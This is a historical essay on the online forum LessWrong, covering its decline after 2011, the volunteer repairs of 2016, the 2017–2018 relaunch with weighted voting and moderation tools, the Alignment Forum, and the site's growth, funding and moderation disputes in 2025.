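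Customs about where to post apparently changed too. A participant in *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex*, a 2015 thread about the scattered sites, noticed that a post good enough to feature in Main six years earlier would now go in an open thread. People were gradually posting less, and in less visible places. If standards rose each year, they could have discouraged more writers in 2012 than in 2009, even though the written rules were much the same.

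### Which came first?

The early dates do allow a partial test, because a cause has to be present before its effect.

| Proposed cause | Present from | LessWrong at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear ownership, awkward software, the custom against politics | 2009 | growing |
| The basilisk affair | July 2010 | growing fast |
| Confusion between Main and Discussion | by 2011 | at its peak, with new posts starting to fall |
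| Too little left to say about rationality | about 2012 | pageviews starting to fall |
| Mass downvoting | 2012, at its worst in 2016 | posts and pageviews already falling |
| Yudkowsky and Alexander publishing elsewhere | 2013 | the same, with most members still active |
| A reputation among rationalists as a bad place to post | no later than 2015 | members leaving in large numbers |

LessWrong's traffic more than quadrupled between May 2009 and April 2011 under the same owners, software and customs that people later blamed. None of these can have started the decline without another cause. Habryka's explanation is best understood as explaining why nobody stopped it. Neglect does little harm while a forum is thriving, but it becomes damaging once attackers arrive and the editors leave.

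The number of new posts on LessWrong had been falling since 2011. The EA Forum's entry on LessWrong attributes the fall to what Yudkowsky and Alexander did around 2013, which is too late to explain the first two years. Rising standards, uncertainty about where to post and a shortage of new subjects fit those years better, though the evidence for all three is mostly members' recollections.

The departures of 2013 explain what happened next much better. Members did not leave in large numbers until 2015, but a delay of about two years is plausible if newcomers needed months to settle in and regulars drifted away only as they noticed who was missing. By then they could go to Slate Star Codex, which had a lively comment section. The vicious circle that Alexander put last on his list would have worked fastest in these years, because it required both a bad reputation and somewhere better to post,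 and LessWrong's members had few other places to post in 2011.

Nearly all these diagnoses came from people looking back from 2015 or later at a forum that was already quiet, which made it easy to mistake the results of the decline for its causes. A comparison with other forums of the same age would help, especially in judging whether people were abandoning long arguments everywhere. Alexandros remarked in passing that he thought Hacker News had also got worse over the years, but much less than LessWrong. However, Hacker News linked to other people's writing, allowed a wider range of subjects and had an owner, Y Combinator, that paid people to look after it, so almost any of the proposed causes could explain the difference.

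## The attempts at revival and the 2017 relaunch

The replies to Vaniver's proposal of December 2015 persuaded him to repair LessWrong instead of closing it. In *Upcoming LW Changes*, posted in February 2016, he announced that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares of MIRI and Matt Fallshaw of Trike Apps supported the repair and had given him authority as an editor to reshape the site. They were too busy to examine every change, so he would decide which ones to accept. Trike's developers still decided when new code was ready to go live.

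### Volunteer repairs in 2016

Vaniver asked for volunteer programmers, whom he would reward with karma, and offered to discuss pay with anyone who could set aside a solid block of time. One of the first features on his list was the link post, which he hoped would bring back writers who had left while letting them keep their own sites and, if they insisted, stay away from LessWrong. Several readers offered to help. Another said that almost nothing had changed in at least three years of reading the site, except that good posts had become scarcer, and did not expect this effort to achieve much.

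He also wanted to counteract whatever was pushing people from Main to Discussion, then to the open threads and finally to other sites. His first step was to turn off posting to Main. As *Posting to Main currently disabled* explains, so few people were looking at Main that authors had to choose between earning more karma there and finding more readers in Discussion.

Tags were to replace the two sections. Each reader would give a tag a bonus or a penalty, and the software would add that number to the score of any post with the tag before deciding what to show. For a reader who set parenting at +3 and meetups at −10, a parenting post with 2 points would rank as if it had 5, and a meetup notice with 12 points as if it had 2. That reader would see only very popular meetup notices.

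Members compiled many more suggestions in *Lesswrong Potential Changes*, including a new home page, a new karma system, a process for welcoming newcomers and a section for "friends of lesswrong" in the diaspora. Volunteers built little of this. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017), Vaniver later explained that he had lacked some of the core skills and had never had time to make the site his top priority.

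The owners had put Vaniver in charge, with permission to change things, but there was hardly anyone to do the work. This attempt stalled even though it lacked the unclear ownership that members had often blamed for the site's troubles.

### The return of the writers

The second attempt began in late November 2016 with the essays by Salamon and Constantin, and it depended on people writing again. The timing was unlucky, because within days Vaniver had to switch off downvoting to stop sockpuppet attacks. He later conceded that the effort might have faltered because disabling downvoting was the best response anyone could manage.

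Raymond Arnold reviewed the first month in *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1*. He liked seeing so much of the community's writing in one place, and thought the posts after the first rush were less inspiring but still decent. He recalled that about 10,000 people subscribed to the feed of posts promoted to Main, but authors had no clear way to get a post into it.

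LessWrong now had link posts, but they were less useful than Vaniver had hoped. Arnold disliked being taken away from the site while browsing, and others agreed. The software did not let people add a description to a link, and clicking on the title took readers to the linked site instead of the comments. One member opened a link only if somebody had already commented with a reason to read it, so a link with no comments was likely to stay that way.

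Gordon Worley, who had started the group publication *Map and Territory* that year, posted only links on LessWrong. He felt unable to share LessWrong articles with outsiders because only people already in its culture respected the site. He might have liked to read a livelier LessWrong, but he wanted his own writing to be respectable to a wider audience.

Another member suggested upvoting almost every comment worth keeping, since ten or twenty upvotes would encourage people to put more work into their next one. A critic replied that upvotes would lose their value if everybody got them. Someone answered that successful computer games reward players just for turning up. The critic said that LessWrong, unlike a game, should care more about who its users were than how many it had. By then, though, the site was short of both readers and good writing, and each shortage made the other worse.

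In the same thread, Vaniver said that he and others had given up on the old code. They planned to build a new site and set up an organisation for the rationalist community, with LessWrong as its main project. He optimistically estimated that they could start moving the database in about two weeks and that the move would take perhaps another week, but warned that he did not know how much to multiply that estimate by. The new site opened to the public about eight months later and replaced the old one after fourteen months.

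### Who rebuilt it, and with what money

Members commenting on Salamon's essay had asked for one person to have the final say. By September 2017, the community had more or less unanimously made Vaniver "benevolent dictator for life", a joking title programmers use for the leader of an open-source project. He left most of the work to Oliver Habryka, who had joined him earlier that year.

The *Timeline of the rationality community* records that lesserwrong.com was registered on 30 May 2017, and that the team posted a welcome message there on 18 June for testers of the private version. By autumn, Habryka had been working mostly on the code for four months. Ben Pace was helping him run the project, Vaniver gave it part of his time at MIRI, and Arnold did part-time web development. Eric Rogstad, who had left Arbital earlier in the year, helped design the underlying system. Harmanas Chopra helped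 build the new karma system and interview users.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, gave $80,000, and Rogstad gave $10,000. The total was less than a third of what Arbital had raised from investors. The team spent it on salaries and running costs, and planned to keep relying on donations. Legally, LessWrong became a project of CFAR, which helped with the accounts and let donors claim tax relief. A member had warned in January that CFAR had its own priorities and might neglect the site, but this was less of a danger now that LessWrong had its own staff.

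### What they changed

Each of the main design choices addressed a complaint that members had been making for years.

| Fault of the original site | Change |
|---|---|
| Old code that volunteers could not easily work on | New software built with common, well-documented tools |
| Uncertainty about where to post | Every post starts on the author's own page, and others can promote it |
| Writers who preferred their own blogs | Automatic copying of blog posts, and powers for authors to moderate the replies |
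| No recent writing that everyone had read | Collections of essays on the front page, with a record of each member's progress |
| Mass downvoting | Weighted votes, and tools to trace and cancel votes |

According to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, the team's message to its testers, almost every developer who had tried to contribute to the old code had given up. The new project's instructions, *Lesswrong2*, include a list of small jobs that newcomers could do in a day of group programming at CFAR, such as adding keyboard shortcuts for bold and italic text. The team also asked people to try to break into the test site before it imported members' private messages.

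The new posting rules combined personal blogs with a shared front page. A post first appeared only on its author's page and to readers who followed that author. A moderator or an author with enough karma could then promote it to the front page. This let beginners publish weak essays and learn from the replies without filling the front page. The software ranked front-page posts by score and age, and moderators chose about three posts a week that they thought the whole community should read.

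An administrator could connect an established blogger's outside blog to a LessWrong account so that each new post appeared in full on both sites. Readers could then comment without leaving LessWrong, which dealt with Arnold's objection to links. Trusted authors would also be able to moderate the comments on their own posts. One blogger, known for writing about social justice, said this mattered more than a rule against politics, because commenters might bring up politics even on a post that avoided it. The blogger would not want to post on a site without being able to ban people who were frightening to deal with.

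The team still wanted to discourage political argument, and considered a separate area for it, hidden from new users. The developers joked about a simpler policy of no politics unless the author was Scott Alexander. The team also advised writers that a post meant mainly to rally people to action, rather than to explain something, probably did not belong on LessWrong.

### Votes that count for more

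On the original site, every vote counted the same. On the new one, a vote's weight was the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma, so a vote was worth 1 from a member with 5 points, 2 from a member with 25, and 5 from a member with 3,125. It would take five accounts with 5 points each to cancel one vote by that last member, so newly created sockpuppets could do less damage.

Weighting would not have stopped Eugine_Nier's original account, which had more than 9,000 points and so would have had a weight of between 5 and 6 for each downvote. The better defence was a set of tools that Habryka and Arnold were building for moderators, meant to show who had voted on a post and which internet address an account came from, and to set all of a user's past and future votes to zero. The targets of mass downvoting had been asking for the ability to cancel votes in this way since 2014.

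Habryka was also trying out a more elaborate system based on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A member's vote would count for more if trusted members had upvoted that member, and the trustworthiness of those members would be calculated in the same way. One critic thought groups would collude to raise one another's scores. Somebody replied that Google had faced many more attackers and had kept its system working by adjusting it. Another member suggested starting from a few accounts the operators named as trustworthy, since a system that treated all accounts alike would be easy to flood with fake ones.

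Several people also objected that karma mostly measured how much someone posted. A commenter on the welcome message proposed calculating it as (*U* − 3*D*) × *P*^0.3 / *R*, where *U* and *D* are a member's total upvotes and downvotes, *P* is the number of posts and comments, and *R* is how many times people have read them. Suppose one writer has published 10 posts and another 100, and every post has 100 reads, 10 upvotes and no downvotes. A simple total would give the second writer ten times as much karma, but this formula gives scores of about 0.2 and 0.4, so the second writer has only twice as much. Another commenter objected that dividing by reads would penalise an essay that reached a large outside audience, because most visitors don't vote.

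The Sequences, a collection of Alexander's essays called *The Codex*, and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel appeared at the top of the front page. The developers had learned from their interviews that most of the best contributors to the old site had spent at least three months reading the Sequences and similar material, along with the comments, before doing anything else. Regular users who had read it all years earlier were less pleased, and one compared the progress counter to being told at every meal how many turnips he still had to eat.

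Little of the revival effort was meant to make LessWrong more respectable. One member urged the team to test the site on people outside the community, such as psychologists, political advisers and national security experts. Someone replied that online communities more often fail by being boring than by being weird.

### From test version to LessWrong

The public test version opened on 20 September 2017. Some members could not log in at first because their email providers rejected the password-reset messages. Ozy Frantz posted two essays the next day, which scored 48 and 19 points but drew only 11 comments in total. A thread of first impressions drew more than 100 comments, many of them complaints about the large type, the grey text and how hard it was to follow a discussion.

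In 2014, members had waited months for a ban. The moderators could now act quickly, but they also made mistakes. One returning member's comments disappeared soon after being posted, and their account was banned until 2021. Habryka apologised and explained that he had mistaken the member for Eugine_Nier, who had been filling the new site with political posts at that moment.

In March 2018 the team asked veteran members whether the new site should take over the old address. Everyone who had at least 1,000 karma the previous September could vote, and the announcement, *Leaving beta*, said a majority against would stop the move. But Vaniver had already said that the old site would probably become an archive in that case, so a vote against was close to a vote to end LessWrong. One commenter on *Leaving beta* who disliked the redesign said they had voted for the move because the conversation was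 on the new site.

Organisers of local groups had a more practical worry, that the new site would bring fewer people to meetups. LessWrong was still the San Francisco meetup's main source of newcomers. The old site had listed upcoming meetups beside every page, and people who came to read an essay would see one in their city and attend. The developers were reluctant to restore the list because they wanted each page to keep the reader's attention on one thing.

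According to the *LW Migration Announcement*, 376 established members could vote, and 102 chose to migrate while 15 chose to archive. That was 87 per cent in favour of migrating, on a turnout of 31 per cent. The team had contacted the eligible members by email or private message. Some of those who didn't vote may have missed the poll, which closed after about a week, but many had probably lost interest in LessWrong by then. The new site took over the old address on the evening of 22 March.

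### What the recovery suggests about the decline

Activity other than commenting recovered after the relaunch. Since the team had changed the code, voting, moderation and layout together, nobody can say how much each change helped. Vaniver had authority in early 2016, and the writers came back that winter, but neither effort had paid staff and neither lasted. The relaunch, the third attempt, had both a leader and people working full time. This supports Habryka's argument that LessWrong went on declining because nobody had the means to look after it, though it does little to explain why activity began to fall in 2011.

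It also counts against the idea that the forum could not survive without its founding authors. Yudkowsky posted there again but did not resume anything like his daily essays. Pace turned one of Yudkowsky's Facebook discussions, with the researchers Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong and others, into a LessWrong post. Alexander's older work was on the front page, while his new essays still appeared first on his own site. As late as the winter of 2025, he asked readers of Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* to donate to LessWrong's operators.

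The new site also borrowed from the sites people had moved to. On 30 December 2017, Arnold (username Raemon) started *Raemon's Shortform*, a page for half-finished thoughts, and asked people to reply as they would to a Facebook post. Short posts of this kind later became a standard feature. The Effective Altruism Forum also adopted the new site's code, as its operators explained in *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement*.

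### The Alignment Forum

In July 2018 the team opened a test version of the AI Alignment Forum, which replaced MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Arnold explained that technical discussions on LessWrong had been valuable partly because newcomers could find and learn from them, but that researchers also needed somewhere semi-private. The team tried to provide both with the new forum. Only members could post on it, but their posts also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment.

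Habryka later described its purpose in an appeal for donations. He wrote that in 2017 an outsider needed more than 200 hours to understand alignment research from public material, if it was possible at all, and that people learned the subject mostly by talking to a few researchers around MIRI and Paul Christiano. By 2020 he thought that someone could get started with 20 to 30 hours of reading on LessWrong. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote that year that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

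Habryka was raising money when he repeated these estimates, and Shah's score was still low. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the years of dispersal were particularly hard on people who wanted to enter the field and knew no one in it.

### LessWrong in 2025 and 2026

LessWrong now belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that grew out of the relaunch team and later separated from CFAR. In a December 2025 appeal, Habryka called that year the site's biggest yet. The site had almost twice as many users as in previous years, and about 65 per cent more visits and pageviews.

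Language models caused some of the growth. They were recommending LessWrong to hundreds or thousands of people a day as a good place to talk about AI, and they were writing many of the posts that people submitted. The amount of new material more than tripled, but much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text, so the number of submissions is a poor guide to the site's health. Moderators had to search the new material for the work of people who might become good contributors, and new software reduced the time this took by about 40 per cent.

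People published 748 posts on LessWrong in November 2025. Of these, 212 were by participants in Inkhaven, a Berkeley residency where 41 writers had paid to spend the month publishing daily. Their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for everybody else's, and made up 11 of the month's 20 highest-scoring posts. One reader thought the front page had felt "corporate" in September and had become much more varied since.

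Members of the original LessWrong had described abandoning drafts because their standards had risen too high. The writers at Inkhaven could not do that because they had to publish daily, and readers liked the results. These writers were unusually able and committed, though, so the deadline may be only part of the reason.

AI had also become much more central to the site's purpose. In a 2016 survey, respondents who wanted a successor to LessWrong to have less about AI outnumbered those who wanted more. By 2025 Habryka was presenting most of Lightcone's work, including LessWrong, as a way to help humanity come to terms with powerful AI. Lightcone had also helped design the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might arrive.

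The forum had become expensive to maintain. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects, apart from its conference venue, used about $1.7 million in donations in 2025. The organisation needed about $2 million for 2026, and Habryka expected to close it if he raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows a total of $1,457,155. Paid staff had solved the problem of neglect, but LessWrong now depended on donors every year, whereas volunteers had kept the original going, though badly.

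Moderation still caused disputes. Habryka spent much of 2025 on it and announced several bans that drew wide attention. An alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout left for a personal website. In *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home*, TurnTrout complained that LessWrong and parts of the rationalist community fell short in honesty, charity and the quality of discussion. TurnTrout revised all 120 of their LessWrong posts and republished them on the new site.
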